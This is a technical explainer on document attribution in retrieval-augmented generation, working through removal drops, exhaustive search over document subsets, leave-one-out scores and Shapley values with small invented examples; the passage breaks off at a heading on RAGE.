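# Exhaustive document removal as a reference for testing source attribution in retrieval-augmented generation

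## Document attribution and what removing a document measures

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents for a question, and a language model answers the question with those documents in its prompt. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. Without documents, it can answer only from its parametric knowledge, which is held in the weights that training produced. The documents supply facts that training missed, and readers can check the answer against them. Document attribution is the task of estimating which of those documents shaped a given answer.

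*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example about an invented country, Suvsambil, so that a model could not already have the answer in its weights. The query, Q, is about the weather there. The search returns three documents: d₁ states that the weather in Suvsambil is sunny, d₂ describes the country as mountainous, and d₃ reports that the sun is shining there today. In general, the search returns a set D = {d₁, ..., dₙ}, and n was ten in the paper's main experiments. The system puts the query and the documents into a single prompt, and we will assume that the model replies "It is sunny".

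### Support and influence

The text of d₁ may support the answer, and its presence in the prompt may have affected what the model wrote. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first relation corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution, or more plainly, support and influence.

Whether a document supports an answer depends only on the two texts. A reader can compare them without knowing where the answer came from, and a classifier that decides whether one passage implies another can do the same faster. Worledge and colleagues point out that the same sources would still corroborate a sentence if a different model had produced it. Influence, however, depends on the particular model. Worledge and colleagues defined it by comparison with a counterfactual version of the model that never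 had the source, and they had training data in mind. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to text in the prompt in *ContextCite*.

Support and causal effect can each occur without the other. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, the passage caused the statement even though nothing in the prompt supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that someone trying to correct the error would want to find that passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate the opposite case in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Asked about the capital of Germany, a model answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have had the answer in its weights and cited a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. The output is the same either way. They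 therefore count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) likewise treats support as necessary but not sufficient for provenance.

There is experimental evidence for this worry. Wallat and colleagues ran Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model for RAG, on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. They took short statements for which the model had given a citation, added them to the end of other documents, and ran the model again. When a statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was chosen at random, and 57% of the time if the model had earlier rated it relevant but not cited it.

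Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and got lower rates. They planted four consecutive words from the model's own answer in a retrieved passage that it had not cited for that claim. On Natural Questions, the citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%). The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based datasets, and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. When they removed the planted words, the rate was zero on all four datasets. The gap between 57% and 14% does not by itself show a difference between models, because the methods also differ. Khan and Bhuyan scored every record, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. They had found that the four words recur in 60–74% of answers even with nothing planted.

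In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. They concede that the model may only have been following an instruction to answer from the passages, since the doctored passage now contained the claim. Either way, the citation changed without a change in the answer, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt. This is a good reason not to treat a model's own citations as evidence of influence, but it does not show whether the name came from the article or from the weights.

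Testing whether a document influenced an answer requires changing the prompt, because a single run shows only what the model wrote with the document present, not what it would have written without it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish "Could this source support the claim?" from "Did this source cause the claim?" and observe that checking for entailment after the fact can address only the first question. They also make a stronger claim, that faithfulness cannot be determined from inputs and outputs alone and requires examining the model's internal computation. When they copied internal activations between runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that the model's decision to add a citation depended heavily on matching names between the question and the document. Their stronger claim seems right if the aim is to learn how a document affected the answer. Removing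 a document can show only that the answer depends on it, but that is most of what one needs to know to decide which documents mattered.

### Scoring a fixed answer

The most obvious way to measure the effect of removing d₁ from the prompt is to have the model write a new answer and check whether the text changes. This requires deciding what counts as a change. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers. If the model writes 3,475,000 meters after a source is removed, the claim is the same, but if it writes "at least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed. A second judge, human or automatic, has to tell such cases apart and will sometimes be wrong.

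Most work on attribution avoids the judge by holding the text fixed. The answer the model gave with all the retrieved documents present becomes the target response, R, and the outcome is the probability the model assigns to that exact text when the prompt changes. Abbas and colleagues call measuring the drop in this probability the dominant approach to attributing an answer to its context. However, the score depends on the exact wording of R, so a document can raise it by making a particular phrasing more likely as well as by supplying a fact. Worledge and colleagues object that loss-based measures in general do not convey the meaning of the output.

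For a subset S of the documents, the subset utility v(S) is the log-probability of the target response when the prompt contains the query and only the documents in S. Nematov and colleagues write it as a sum over the response's tokens r₁, r₂, ..., r_T:

v(S) = log P(r₁ | Q, S) + log P(r₂ | r₁, Q, S) + ... + log P(r_T | r₁, ..., r_T₋₁, Q, S)

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum and avoids the tiny numbers that usually result from multiplying probabilities over a few hundred tokens. Since no probability exceeds one, v(S) is at most zero, and values closer to zero mean stronger support for the response.

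The terms of the sum come from teacher forcing. This procedure gives the model the target response up to each position, regardless of what the model would have written itself, and measures the probability it assigns to the next target token. In ordinary generation, the model continues from the tokens it has picked, so an early departure from the target can change everything that follows.

The table below shows an example calculation for the answer "It is sunny", with each word treated as one token. The probabilities are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

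| Token | Probability given d₁, d₂ and d₃ | Logarithm | Probability given d₂ alone | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| sunny | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| Whole response | 0.36 | −1.02 | 0.009 | −4.71 |

So v(D) is −1.02 and v({d₂}) is −4.71. If the model were generating freely with only the document about mountains, it might well have written "I don't know". Teacher forcing instead supplies "It is" and measures the probability that "sunny" comes next, which is now low. The first two words are equally probable in both conditions, so the whole difference comes from "sunny", the word that states the fact. In real responses the difference is spread over more words, and someone interested in one statement can restrict the sum to its tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this, conditioning on the context, the query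 and the part of the response that precedes the statement.

### The removal drop

The removal drop of a set S is the utility lost when S leaves the prompt:

removal drop of S = v(D) − v(D \ S)

where D \ S means the documents of D that are not in S. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, state the general problem in the same counterfactual form, as estimating how the model's behaviour would have differed with parts of the context gone. They work with single tokens of the prompt, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly with sentences. In RAG the natural unit is the retrieved document.

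In the example, removing d₁ and d₃ together leaves only d₂, and the drop is −1.02 − (−4.71) = 3.69. Because the logarithms are natural, this means the response has become about forty times less probable (0.009, down from 0.36). Removing only d₁ leaves the report that the sun is shining in the prompt, so the probability of "sunny" might fall only from 0.80 to 0.72, a drop of 0.11. Removing only d₂ might raise it slightly, to 0.84, a drop of −0.05. A negative drop is valid and means that the model assigns its answer a slightly higher probability without the document.

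Document d₁ states the answer outright, yet its removal drop is close to zero. The removal drop measures how much this model's support for this response depends on a document being in the prompt, given everything else the model can draw on, including the other documents and its weights.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, focus on knowledge stored in the model's weights. They distinguish between asking whether a passage's text contributed to a response and asking whether the knowledge in it did. In their example, a passage of documentation correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library for data analysis. A model that learned this fact in training may give the same answer without the passage, which then gets a low score even though it is relevant and correct. Trinh and colleagues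 regard this as a failure of the methods, because a reader cannot tell such a score from that of an irrelevant passage, and a system that discards low-scoring passages may remove the evidence a user needs to verify the answer.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the score is for. The score would mislead someone choosing which passages to show a user, but it is correct as a measure of which passages changed the answer, because this one did not. Using an invented country, Suvsambil, avoids the problem because no model has learned its weather in training.

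### Why attribution methods need a reference

Many methods produce attribution scores without removing every document in turn. ContextCite deletes random portions of the context a few dozen times and fits a linear model to the results. Other methods use gradients or add up attention weights, which govern how much each position in a text draws on the others. Each method returns one score per document. If one puts d₁ far ahead of d₃ and another ranks them level, no later observation reveals how much d₁ contributed, so we can't tell which method is right. Wallat and colleagues name this lack of ground truth as an obstacle to evaluating faithfulness, and it is also an obstacle to comparing attribution methods.

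Many question-answering datasets include human relevance labels, which mark the passages that annotators judged to contain the answer. An attribution method could be scored by how highly it ranks those passages. This would test whether the method finds passages that support the answer, but the labels are the same whichever model later reads the passages, so they don't measure which ones affected a particular model's answer.

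In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) called a passage useful to a given model if the model answered a question correctly with that passage and incorrectly with no passage. Across four models, on Natural Questions and a set of factual questions from Bing's search logs, only about half of the human-annotated passages met this definition. Some failed because the model could already answer unaided. Others failed even though the model needed help, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it could not make use of the text, since the passages that failed were on average harder for the models to predict. Models usually did better with the human-annotated passages than with passages chosen for a different model, though worse than with passages chosen for themselves. These results show that a passage's effect varies with the model, which a single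 set of human labels cannot reflect. However, the test checks for correct answers, one passage at a time, so it does not measure influence on a fixed response.

Exhaustive removal computes a reference from the model itself. It removes every possible set of k documents in turn, records each removal drop, and treats the set with the largest drop as the correct result. Papers often call this result ground truth, but whether that name is accurate depends on assumptions about the score, about how deleting a document changes the prompt, and about whether the largest drop is the right thing to look for.

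## Searching every set of k documents

Nematov and colleagues used exhaustive removal to test how well attribution methods find the documents whose joint removal most damages the target response.

### The procedure

The search starts from the target response R and a value of k that the experimenter chooses. For each set S of k documents, a program rebuilds the prompt without S, computes v(D \ S), and subtracts it from v(D). The set with the largest removal drop is the optimal removal set:

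S*ₖ = argmax of v(D) − v(D \ S), over all S ⊂ D with |S| = k

Here |S| is the number of documents in S, and argmax means the set that makes the expression largest. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) candidate sets, or 45 when choosing two documents from ten.

```
input: query Q, documents D, set size k

R         = the model's answer to Q with all of D in the prompt
full      = v(D)                  # log-likelihood of R given Q and D
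best_drop = minus infinity

for each set S of k documents in D:
    drop = full - v(D \ S)        # the same R, scored without S
    if drop > best_drop:
        best_drop = drop
        best_set  = S

return best_set, best_drop
```

Since v(D) is the same for every candidate set S, the largest drop comes from removing the set that leaves the lowest v(D \ S). The search is therefore equivalent to finding the n − k documents that together support the response least when the prompt contains no others.

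The scale of v therefore doesn't matter, as long as a higher probability always gets a higher value. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) divides the drop in log-likelihood by the number of tokens in the response, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit ContextCite's linear model to the logit of the probability, log(p/(1 − p)). The search would return the same set on either scale.

With k = 1, each candidate is a single document and its removal drop is its leave-one-out score, so the search returns the document with the highest such score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise call leave-one-out an oracle at k = 1 for one of their evaluation metrics, the top-k log-probability drop, which measures the drop when a method's k highest-scoring sources are removed together. A comparison at k = 1 can therefore show only whether a method agrees with leave-one-out about the top document. For larger k,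 the search adds information beyond leave-one-out scores, and the drop at S*ₖ is the most that any method could achieve on the metric. Nematov and colleagues ran the search for k from 2 to 5.

### A worked example

Suppose a query about the weather in Suvsambil returns four documents, renumbered d₁ to d₄. Documents d₁ and d₂ both report that it is sunny, d₃ gives the temperature, and d₄ describes the mountains. The model outputs, "It is sunny and 25 degrees."

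In this made-up example, v(∅) = −20 with no documents. The utility rises by 12 if the prompt contains d₁, d₂ or both, and by another 5 if it contains d₃. Including d₄ makes no difference, so v(D) = −20 + 12 + 5 = −3. The table lists every removal for k = 1, 2 and 3.

| k | Set removed | Documents left | v of the documents left | Removal drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {d₁} | d₂, d₃, d₄ | −3 | 0 |
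| 1 | {d₂} | d₁, d₃, d₄ | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | {d₃} | d₁, d₂, d₄ | −8 | 5 |
| 1 | {d₄} | d₁, d₂, d₃ | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | {d₁, d₂} | d₃, d₄ | −15 | 12 |
| 2 | {d₁, d₃} | d₂, d₄ | −8 | 5 |
| 2 | {d₁, d₄} | d₂, d₃ | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | {d₂, d₃} | d₁, d₄ | −8 | 5 |
| 2 | {d₂, d₄} | d₁, d₃ | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | {d₃, d₄} | d₁, d₂ | −8 | 5 |
| 3 | {d₁, d₂, d₃} | d₄ | −20 | 17 |
| 3 | {d₁, d₂, d₄} | d₃ | −15 | 12 |
| 3 | {d₁, d₃, d₄} | d₂ | −8 | 5 |
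| 3 | {d₂, d₃, d₄} | d₁ | −8 | 5 |

The search returns {d₃} at k = 1, with a drop of 5. At k = 2 it returns {d₁, d₂}, with a drop of 12. At k = 3 it returns {d₁, d₂, d₃}, with a drop of 17, which is everything the documents contributed.

The leave-one-out scores of the four documents are 0, 0, 5 and 0. Both weather reports score the same as the description of the mountains, even though the reports together account for 12 of the 17 points. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes the same problem for single words. Deleting any one of the three adjectives in "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" leaves a classifier's prediction unchanged. Searching pairs solves the problem for d₁ and d₂ because one of the six candidates removes both copies. With three copies, the search would need k = 3.

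The documents whose removal lowers the utility most may not be the ones that best support the answer on their own. In the example, d₁ and d₃ alone give a utility of −3, as high as with all four documents. But removing that pair lowers the utility by only 5, because the information about the sun is still in d₂.

### Optimal sets that are not nested

The best single document to remove, d₃, is not in the best pair, {d₁, d₂}, so the optimal sets for k = 1 and k = 2 are not nested.

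This matters because most attribution methods give each document one score, which produces a single ranking. A ranking that matches the search at k = 1 must put d₃ first, so its top two include d₃, which is not in the optimal pair. The ranking d₃, d₁, d₂, d₄ matches the search at k = 1 and k = 3 but includes only one of the two documents in the optimal pair at k = 2. The ranking d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄ matches at k = 2 and k = 3 but has the wrong document first. No other ranking does better, so even a method that used the exact values of v would fall short of full precision at some k if it had to give each document a single score.

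Zhou and Shah study comprehensiveness, a metric that does have a single best ranking. It is the average drop in the model's output as input features are deleted one at a time in order of their scores, taken over every stage from no deletions to all of them. Its value depends only on the order of deletion, so trying every order would find the best one. Zhou and Shah use a beam search instead, which keeps only the most promising partial orders, because their sentences average 19 words and have far too many orders to try.

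In the four-document example, the best order is d₁ and d₂ (either can go first), then d₃, then d₄. The drops for k = 0 to 4 are 0, 0, 12, 17 and 17, an average of 9.2. Putting d₃ first gives at most 0, 5, 5, 17 and 17, an average of 8.8. The separate optima for each k are 0, 5, 12, 17 and 17, an average of 10.2, which no single order can reach. The ranking that is best overall therefore scores highest on a metric averaged over all k, whereas exhaustive search has a separate correct result for each k.

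How often this happens with retrieved documents is unclear, but there is evidence from statistics, where researchers look for the k data points whose removal would most change a fitted model. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, compute this optimal set exactly for a class of linear regressions. They traced how the set changed with k in seven randomized trials of microcredit and found that non-nested sets were common. Most departures from nesting were brief, but in a trial from Mongolia a single break changed the optimal set permanently.

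Nesting also determines whether a faster search would work. Greedy removal takes out the document whose removal causes the largest drop, recomputes the drops for the rest, and repeats until k documents are gone. It never puts a document back, so its sets are always nested. In the example, it removes d₃ first and reaches a drop of 5 at k = 2, no matter how it breaks the tie for the second document. Removing the best pair gives a drop of 12.

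Greedy removal is not a safe substitute for searching every set when the reference will judge other methods by the documents they pick. Konrad and Kuschnig found that greedy sets often differ from the optimal ones, though greedy removal usually came close to the largest possible effect even when it picked the wrong members. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, compared several shortcuts on regression problems and found that only greedy removal passed all their tests. However, they were testing whether dropping less than 1% of the data could reverse a study's conclusion, and a method can detect this without finding the exact set.

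### What the search leaves undecided

The procedure does not determine k, so it has to be chosen before the search. Of the ten documents that Nematov and colleagues used for each query, five could contribute to the answer, four were on the same topic but did not help, and one was irrelevant. Their largest k equals the number that could contribute. But the number of documents that affect a response varies from query to query, so a k that suits one answer will be too large or too small for another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted the sentences whose individual removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. On Natural Questions, where contexts averaged about 100 sentences, 95% of statements had six or fewer such sentences. For summaries of news articles, 95% had eleven or fewer. These counts miss any sentence whose content appears elsewhere in the context, so they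 are probably too low.

If k is larger than the number of documents that affect the answer, the search fills the set with documents that make no difference. Suppose that only d₁ affects the answer and removing it causes a drop of 12. At k = 2, removing {d₁, d₂}, {d₁, d₃} or {d₁, d₄} also causes a drop of 12, so the second document in the optimal set is arbitrary.

Konrad and Kuschnig recommend reporting the largest effect over a range of k. In the four-document example, the largest effects are 5, 12, 17 and 17 for k = 1 to 4. The curve is flat after k = 3 because removing three documents already takes away everything the documents contributed. A range of results is more informative than a result at one k, but stopping at the first flat stretch isn't safe. If three documents repeated the only useful fact, the largest drops for k = 1 to 3 would be 0, 0 and 12, and someone who stopped at k =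 2 would conclude that the documents had no effect.

The formula for S*ₖ also assumes that one set is best. If several sets tie, all of them are optimal, and the pseudocode returns the first one it reaches. Exact ties are unlikely with real log-probabilities, but near-ties cause a similar problem. Suppose the temperature in d₃ were worth 11.9 instead of 5. The best pair would still be {d₁, d₂}, with a drop of 12. If it were worth 12.1, the best pair would be d₃ with any other document. The largest drop would rise only from 12 to 12.1, but the new optimal set might share no documents with the old one.

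Konrad and Kuschnig make the general point that the size of the largest effect is more stable than the identity of the set that produces it. In their simulations, the estimated effects were close to the true ones even in moderate samples, but the sets converged more slowly where the best set was not clearly separated from the others. In document removal, if each utility could be wrong by up to ε, the search is certain to return the right set only when the best drop exceeds the second best by more than 2ε. The search already computes both drops, so reporting the gap takes no extra computation. When the two are nearly tied, a method that picks the second-best set has made only a small error.

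Negative removal drops are a further complication. Nematov and colleagues observe that a larger set of documents does not necessarily have higher utility, and suggest that extra text distracts the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they measured the quality of new answers instead of the probability of a fixed one. Llama-3-8B answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, somewhat better when it saw only the two to eight sentences that ContextCite scored highest than when it saw the full context.

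Suppose a query returns three documents that affect the utility independently. Document a raises the utility by 12, b lowers it by 1, and c lowers it by 2. Removing a alone gives a drop of 12. At k = 2 the search must remove two documents, and the largest possible drop is 11, from removing {a, b}. So b is in the optimal removal set even though the model gives its answer a higher probability without b.

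*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by searching all sets of at most k training points. With that rule, the result here is {a} for every k. This seems the better definition for finding the documents that an answer depends on. Requiring exactly k documents has a practical advantage, however, because the reference set is then always the same size as the top k of the method under test.

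Some methods set negative drops to zero. *The Laws of Context Allocation* does this before turning the drops into shares. Trinh and colleagues do the same in their adaptation of AttriBoT, a method that approximates leave-one-out scores. In an exhaustive search, this would not change the result as long as at least one set had a positive drop. When documents are scored individually, it removes useful information, because a document that works against the answer gets the same score as one with no effect.

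Finally, the search returns a set of documents without dividing the credit among them. At k = 3 in the worked example, it returns {d₁, d₂, d₃} with a drop of 17, but this doesn't show that d₃ accounts for 5 of the drop and the two weather reports share the other 12.

### When single removals are enough

In one important case the search is unnecessary. Suppose that each document dᵢ adds a fixed amount wᵢ to the utility, whatever else is in the prompt:

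v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of wᵢ over the documents in S

Removing document i then lowers v by wᵢ, so its leave-one-out score is wᵢ. Removing a set S lowers v by the sum of the wᵢ in S, because the other terms cancel in v(D) − v(D \ S). Among sets of k documents, this sum is largest for the k documents with the highest leave-one-out scores, so they form S*ₖ. One ranking therefore gives the optimal set for every k, the optimal sets are nested (apart from ties), and n single-document removals are enough to find them all.

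Real cases can come close to this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica in January, with a 98-sentence Wikipedia article as context. Two sentences seemed to be responsible for most of the answer, one about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula and the other about monthly averages at McMurdo Station. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one. They measured these effects on the logit scale, but the conclusion also holds for log-probabilities, because changing the scale doesn't change the order of the leave-one-out scores or the optimal set.

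The sum does not have to be exact either. If the joint drop of every set of k documents is within δ of the sum of its members' leave-one-out scores, then the top k by leave-one-out have a joint drop at most 2δ below the best possible. They are the optimal set if the kth and (k + 1)th scores are more than 2δ apart. However, δ cannot be determined from single removals. In the worked example, the leave-one-out scores of d₁ and d₂ add up to 0, but their joint drop is 12, which can only be measured by removing them together.

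Statisticians have used the same shortcut. Huang and colleagues describe a method that computes the exact effect of dropping each data point alone, then adds up the largest effects to estimate the effect of dropping those points together. It can fail in the same way, through masking, where one outlier hides the effect of another.

Hu and colleagues calculated how much the effect of removing duplicates together can differ from the sum of their separate effects in linear regression. If a data point appears c times, removing all the copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, where h is the leverage of each copy, a measure of how strongly its position lets it pull the fitted line. For two copies with a leverage of 0.4 each, the ratio is 6, whereas adding their separate effects would give 2. They also found cases where removing two points together has less effect than removing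 one of them. In the document example, the ratio is infinite because removing one weather report has no effect.

The search can also be avoided for some effects that are not additive. In the regressions that Konrad and Kuschnig study, the effect of removing a set is a ratio whose numerator and denominator are both built from sums over single points. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the largest ratio, uses it to score every point, takes the k highest-scoring points, and computes the actual ratio for that set. This ratio becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the set stops changing, which took a median of three rounds in their timing tests. The algorithm found the optimum in every simulated dataset small enough to check by trying every set, with more than 10,000 datasets for each design.

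The algorithm works because an exact formula gives the effect of any removal in terms of quantities defined for individual points. The log-likelihood of a response under a language model has no such formula. Nematov and colleagues also describe their utility as non-additive and say that documents' contributions often depend on one another. They tried every set to be certain of finding the optimum.

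## Other exact references: leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and smallest answer-changing sets

Exhaustive search needs a value of k and returns a set without dividing the credit among its members. Three other references also come from ablation, which compares prompts containing different documents. Leave-one-out scores and exact Shapley values give every document a number, while the RAGE system finds the smallest set of documents whose removal changes the answer. None relies on sampling or a fitted approximation, but they can disagree with the optimal removal sets and with one another because they measure different things.

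### Leave-one-out scores

As a formula, the leave-one-out score of dᵢ is:

LOO(dᵢ) = v(D) − v(D \ {dᵢ})

Computing leave-one-out scores for n documents takes n + 1 evaluations, one for v(D) and one for each removal. In the four-document example, where d₁ and d₂ both report sunshine, the scores are (0, 0, 5, 0).

The zeros for d₁ and d₂ are arguably correct. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss a similar case from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. Lipton holds that the temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. By this standard the leave-one-out scores are right, because the answer needs d₃ but could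 do without either one of the weather reports.

The same scores would be a poor basis for paying sources. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, want to compensate publishers whose pages contribute to AI-generated search answers. They object that leave-one-out gives too little credit to sources that repeat each other, and that the scores need not add up to the total. Here they add up to 5, although the documents together raise the utility by 17. The sum can also be too high. If two documents raise the utility by 12 together but by nothing separately, each has a leave-one-out score of 12, and the two scores add up to 24.

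### Exact Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory and divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the documents, and the payoff is v(D) − v(∅), the utility they add to an empty prompt.

Suppose the documents join the prompt one at a time in a random order. A document's marginal contribution is the change in utility when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of this change over all n! orders. These orders only determine which documents are already present. They don't describe how the documents are arranged in the prompt. Many orders put the same set S ahead of dᵢ, so grouping them gives a sum over sets:

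φᵢ = sum over S ⊆ D \ {dᵢ} of [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {dᵢ}) − v(S)]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the documents in S come before dᵢ. The table applies the formula to d₁ in the four-document example.

| Documents already present | Probability | Gain from adding d₁ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 12 |
| d₃ | 1/12 | 12 |
| d₄ | 1/12 | 12 |
| d₃ and d₄ | 1/12 | 12 |
| Any set containing d₂ | 1/2 | 0 |

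In half of the orderings, d₁ comes before d₂ and adds 12. In the rest it comes after d₂ and adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 6. The same holds for d₂. Document d₃ always adds 5 and d₄ always adds 0. The Shapley values are therefore (6, 6, 5, 0), which add up to 17.

The leave-one-out score is the marginal contribution of a document that arrives last, and it has a weight of 1/n in this average. Kumar and colleagues regard this averaging as a weakness of Shapley values for anyone who wants to know what to change, because it hides the effect of any particular change. For example, deleting d₁ has no effect on the answer, although d₁'s Shapley value of 6 might suggest that deleting it would weaken the answer.

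Exact Shapley values require the utility of every subset of documents, which takes 2ⁿ evaluations, or 16 for four documents and 1,024 for ten. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, consider the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. These utilities include v(D \ S) for every possible removal, so anyone who has computed exact Shapley values can find the optimal removal set for every k without running the model again.

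### The Shapley axioms

The main argument for Shapley values is that no other scoring rule satisfies the following four axioms.

- **Efficiency:** The scores add up to v(D) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** Two documents that would add the same amount to every set containing neither of them get the same score.
- **Null player:** A document that never changes the utility gets a score of zero.
- **Additivity:** For two utility functions v and w on the same documents, each document's score under v + w is its score under v plus its score under w.

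In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state the result for every utility function with v(∅) = 0. A log-likelihood is not zero for an empty prompt, but subtracting v(∅) from every utility makes it zero and, as Patel and colleagues note, leaves every marginal contribution unchanged. The axioms therefore hold for any measure of how well a set of documents supports an answer.

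Nematov and colleagues mistakenly write that the axioms are "generally not satisfied in our RAG setting" because the log-likelihood is non-additive. They describe additivity as v(S₁ ∪ S₂) = v(S₁) + v(S₂) for sets with no document in common. This condition on the utility function does fail in RAG. In the example, d₁ and d₂ are each worth 12 alone, but together they are worth 12, not 24. The additivity axiom, however, is a condition on the scoring rule. Sobolev, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, writes it as φᵢ(v + u) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(u), where v and u are two different games.

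The example splits into two such games. In the first, a set of documents has value 12 if it contains d₁ or d₂, and the Shapley values are (6, 6, 0, 0). In the second, a set has value 5 if it contains d₃, and the Shapley values are (0, 0, 5, 0). The Shapley values add up to (6, 6, 5, 0), as the axiom requires, even though d₁ and d₂ repeat each other.

The proof that the Shapley value is unique shows why overlap between documents causes no difficulty. Consider a game that pays an amount c only when every document in some set T is present. The null player axiom gives nothing to documents outside T. Symmetry and efficiency then split c equally among the members of T. Sarpong and Commey explain that every utility function is a combination of games of this form, so additivity determines the scores for all of them. The example is the sum of four such games:

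- 12 if d₁ is present
- 12 if d₂ is present
- −12 if both d₁ and d₂ are present
- 5 if d₃ is present

Document d₁ gets 12 from the first game and half of −12 from the third, for a total of 6. The negative term corrects for the repetition. If v were a sum of separate document contributions, every game in the list would involve only one document, and each Shapley value would equal the document's leave-one-out score.

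When v is not such a sum, adding up documents' Shapley values does not predict the effect of removing those documents. The values for d₁ and d₃ add up to 11, but removing both lowers the utility by only 5. The same problem affects Kernel SHAP, which fits a linear model to the utilities of different subsets. This model is additive over documents by construction. Nematov and colleagues instead say that the scores satisfy the additivity axiom by construction, but that axiom uses the other sense of "additive". Fitted to all subsets with the appropriate weights, Kernel SHAP returns the exact Shapley values, as Sarpong and Commey explain. Its linear model would then predict a utility of −14 for a prompt containing only d₁, but the true utility is −8.

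This confusion is easy to make because the terminology varies. *SHAP-XRT* (2022) uses the name "Additivity" for the efficiency axiom and "Linearity" for the axiom about sums of games. Randl and colleagues likewise call a method additive if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline.

Nematov and colleagues still used the correct formula, so the error affects only how they interpret their results. If Shapley values miss some documents in an optimal removal set, a violated axiom cannot be the reason. Sarpong and Commey cite Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who showed with counterexamples that a score can satisfy the axioms and still be unsuitable for selecting subsets.

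Kumar and colleagues question whether additivity is desirable, arguing that the sum of two games has little meaning and that the axiom serves mainly to make the solution unique. This objection is weaker for log-likelihoods, because they are sums over tokens and each token defines its own game. Additivity then means that a document's score for the whole answer equals the sum of its scores for the individual tokens, which helps show which words the document affected.

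### Agreement with the optimal removal sets

The next table compares the two sets of scores with the optimal removal sets. Precision@k is the share of a method's top k documents that belong to the optimal removal set of size k.

| k | Optimal removal set | Top k by leave-one-out | Precision@k | Top k by Shapley value | Precision@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {d₃} | d₃ | 1 | d₁ or d₂ | 0 |
| 2 | {d₁, d₂} | d₃ and one of d₁, d₂ and d₄ | 1/2 or 0 | d₁ and d₂ | 1 |

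Leave-one-out matches the search at k = 1 by definition. At k = 2 its precision depends on how it breaks a three-way tie for second place. Picking d₁ or d₂ gives 1/2, picking d₄ gives 0, and a random choice gives 1/3 on average. A program that keeps tied documents in their original order would score 1/2 here, but it would score 0 if the description of the mountains (d₄) came first. Shapley values also tie d₁ and d₂, but this makes no difference because both choices are wrong at k = 1 and both documents are included at k = 2.

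With real log-probabilities these would be near-ties. A small fluctuation would then decide which document ranked second by leave-one-out, so the precision would still vary between 0 and 1/2 for reasons that have little to do with the documents.

No single ranking can match the search at both values of k here, and whether the Shapley ranking is right at k = 1 or k = 2 depends on how much the temperature in d₃ is worth. If it is worth less than 6, as with the original value of 5, the two weather reports have the highest Shapley values, so the ranking is right at k = 2 and wrong at k = 1. If it is worth between 6 and 12, d₃ has the highest Shapley value, so the ranking is right at k = 1, but its top two documents include only one of the weather reports. The two methods can disagree even when they use the same utilities, because Shapley values average a document's contribution over all subsets,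 while the search measures the damage from removing one set.

### RAGE and the smallest answer-changing set

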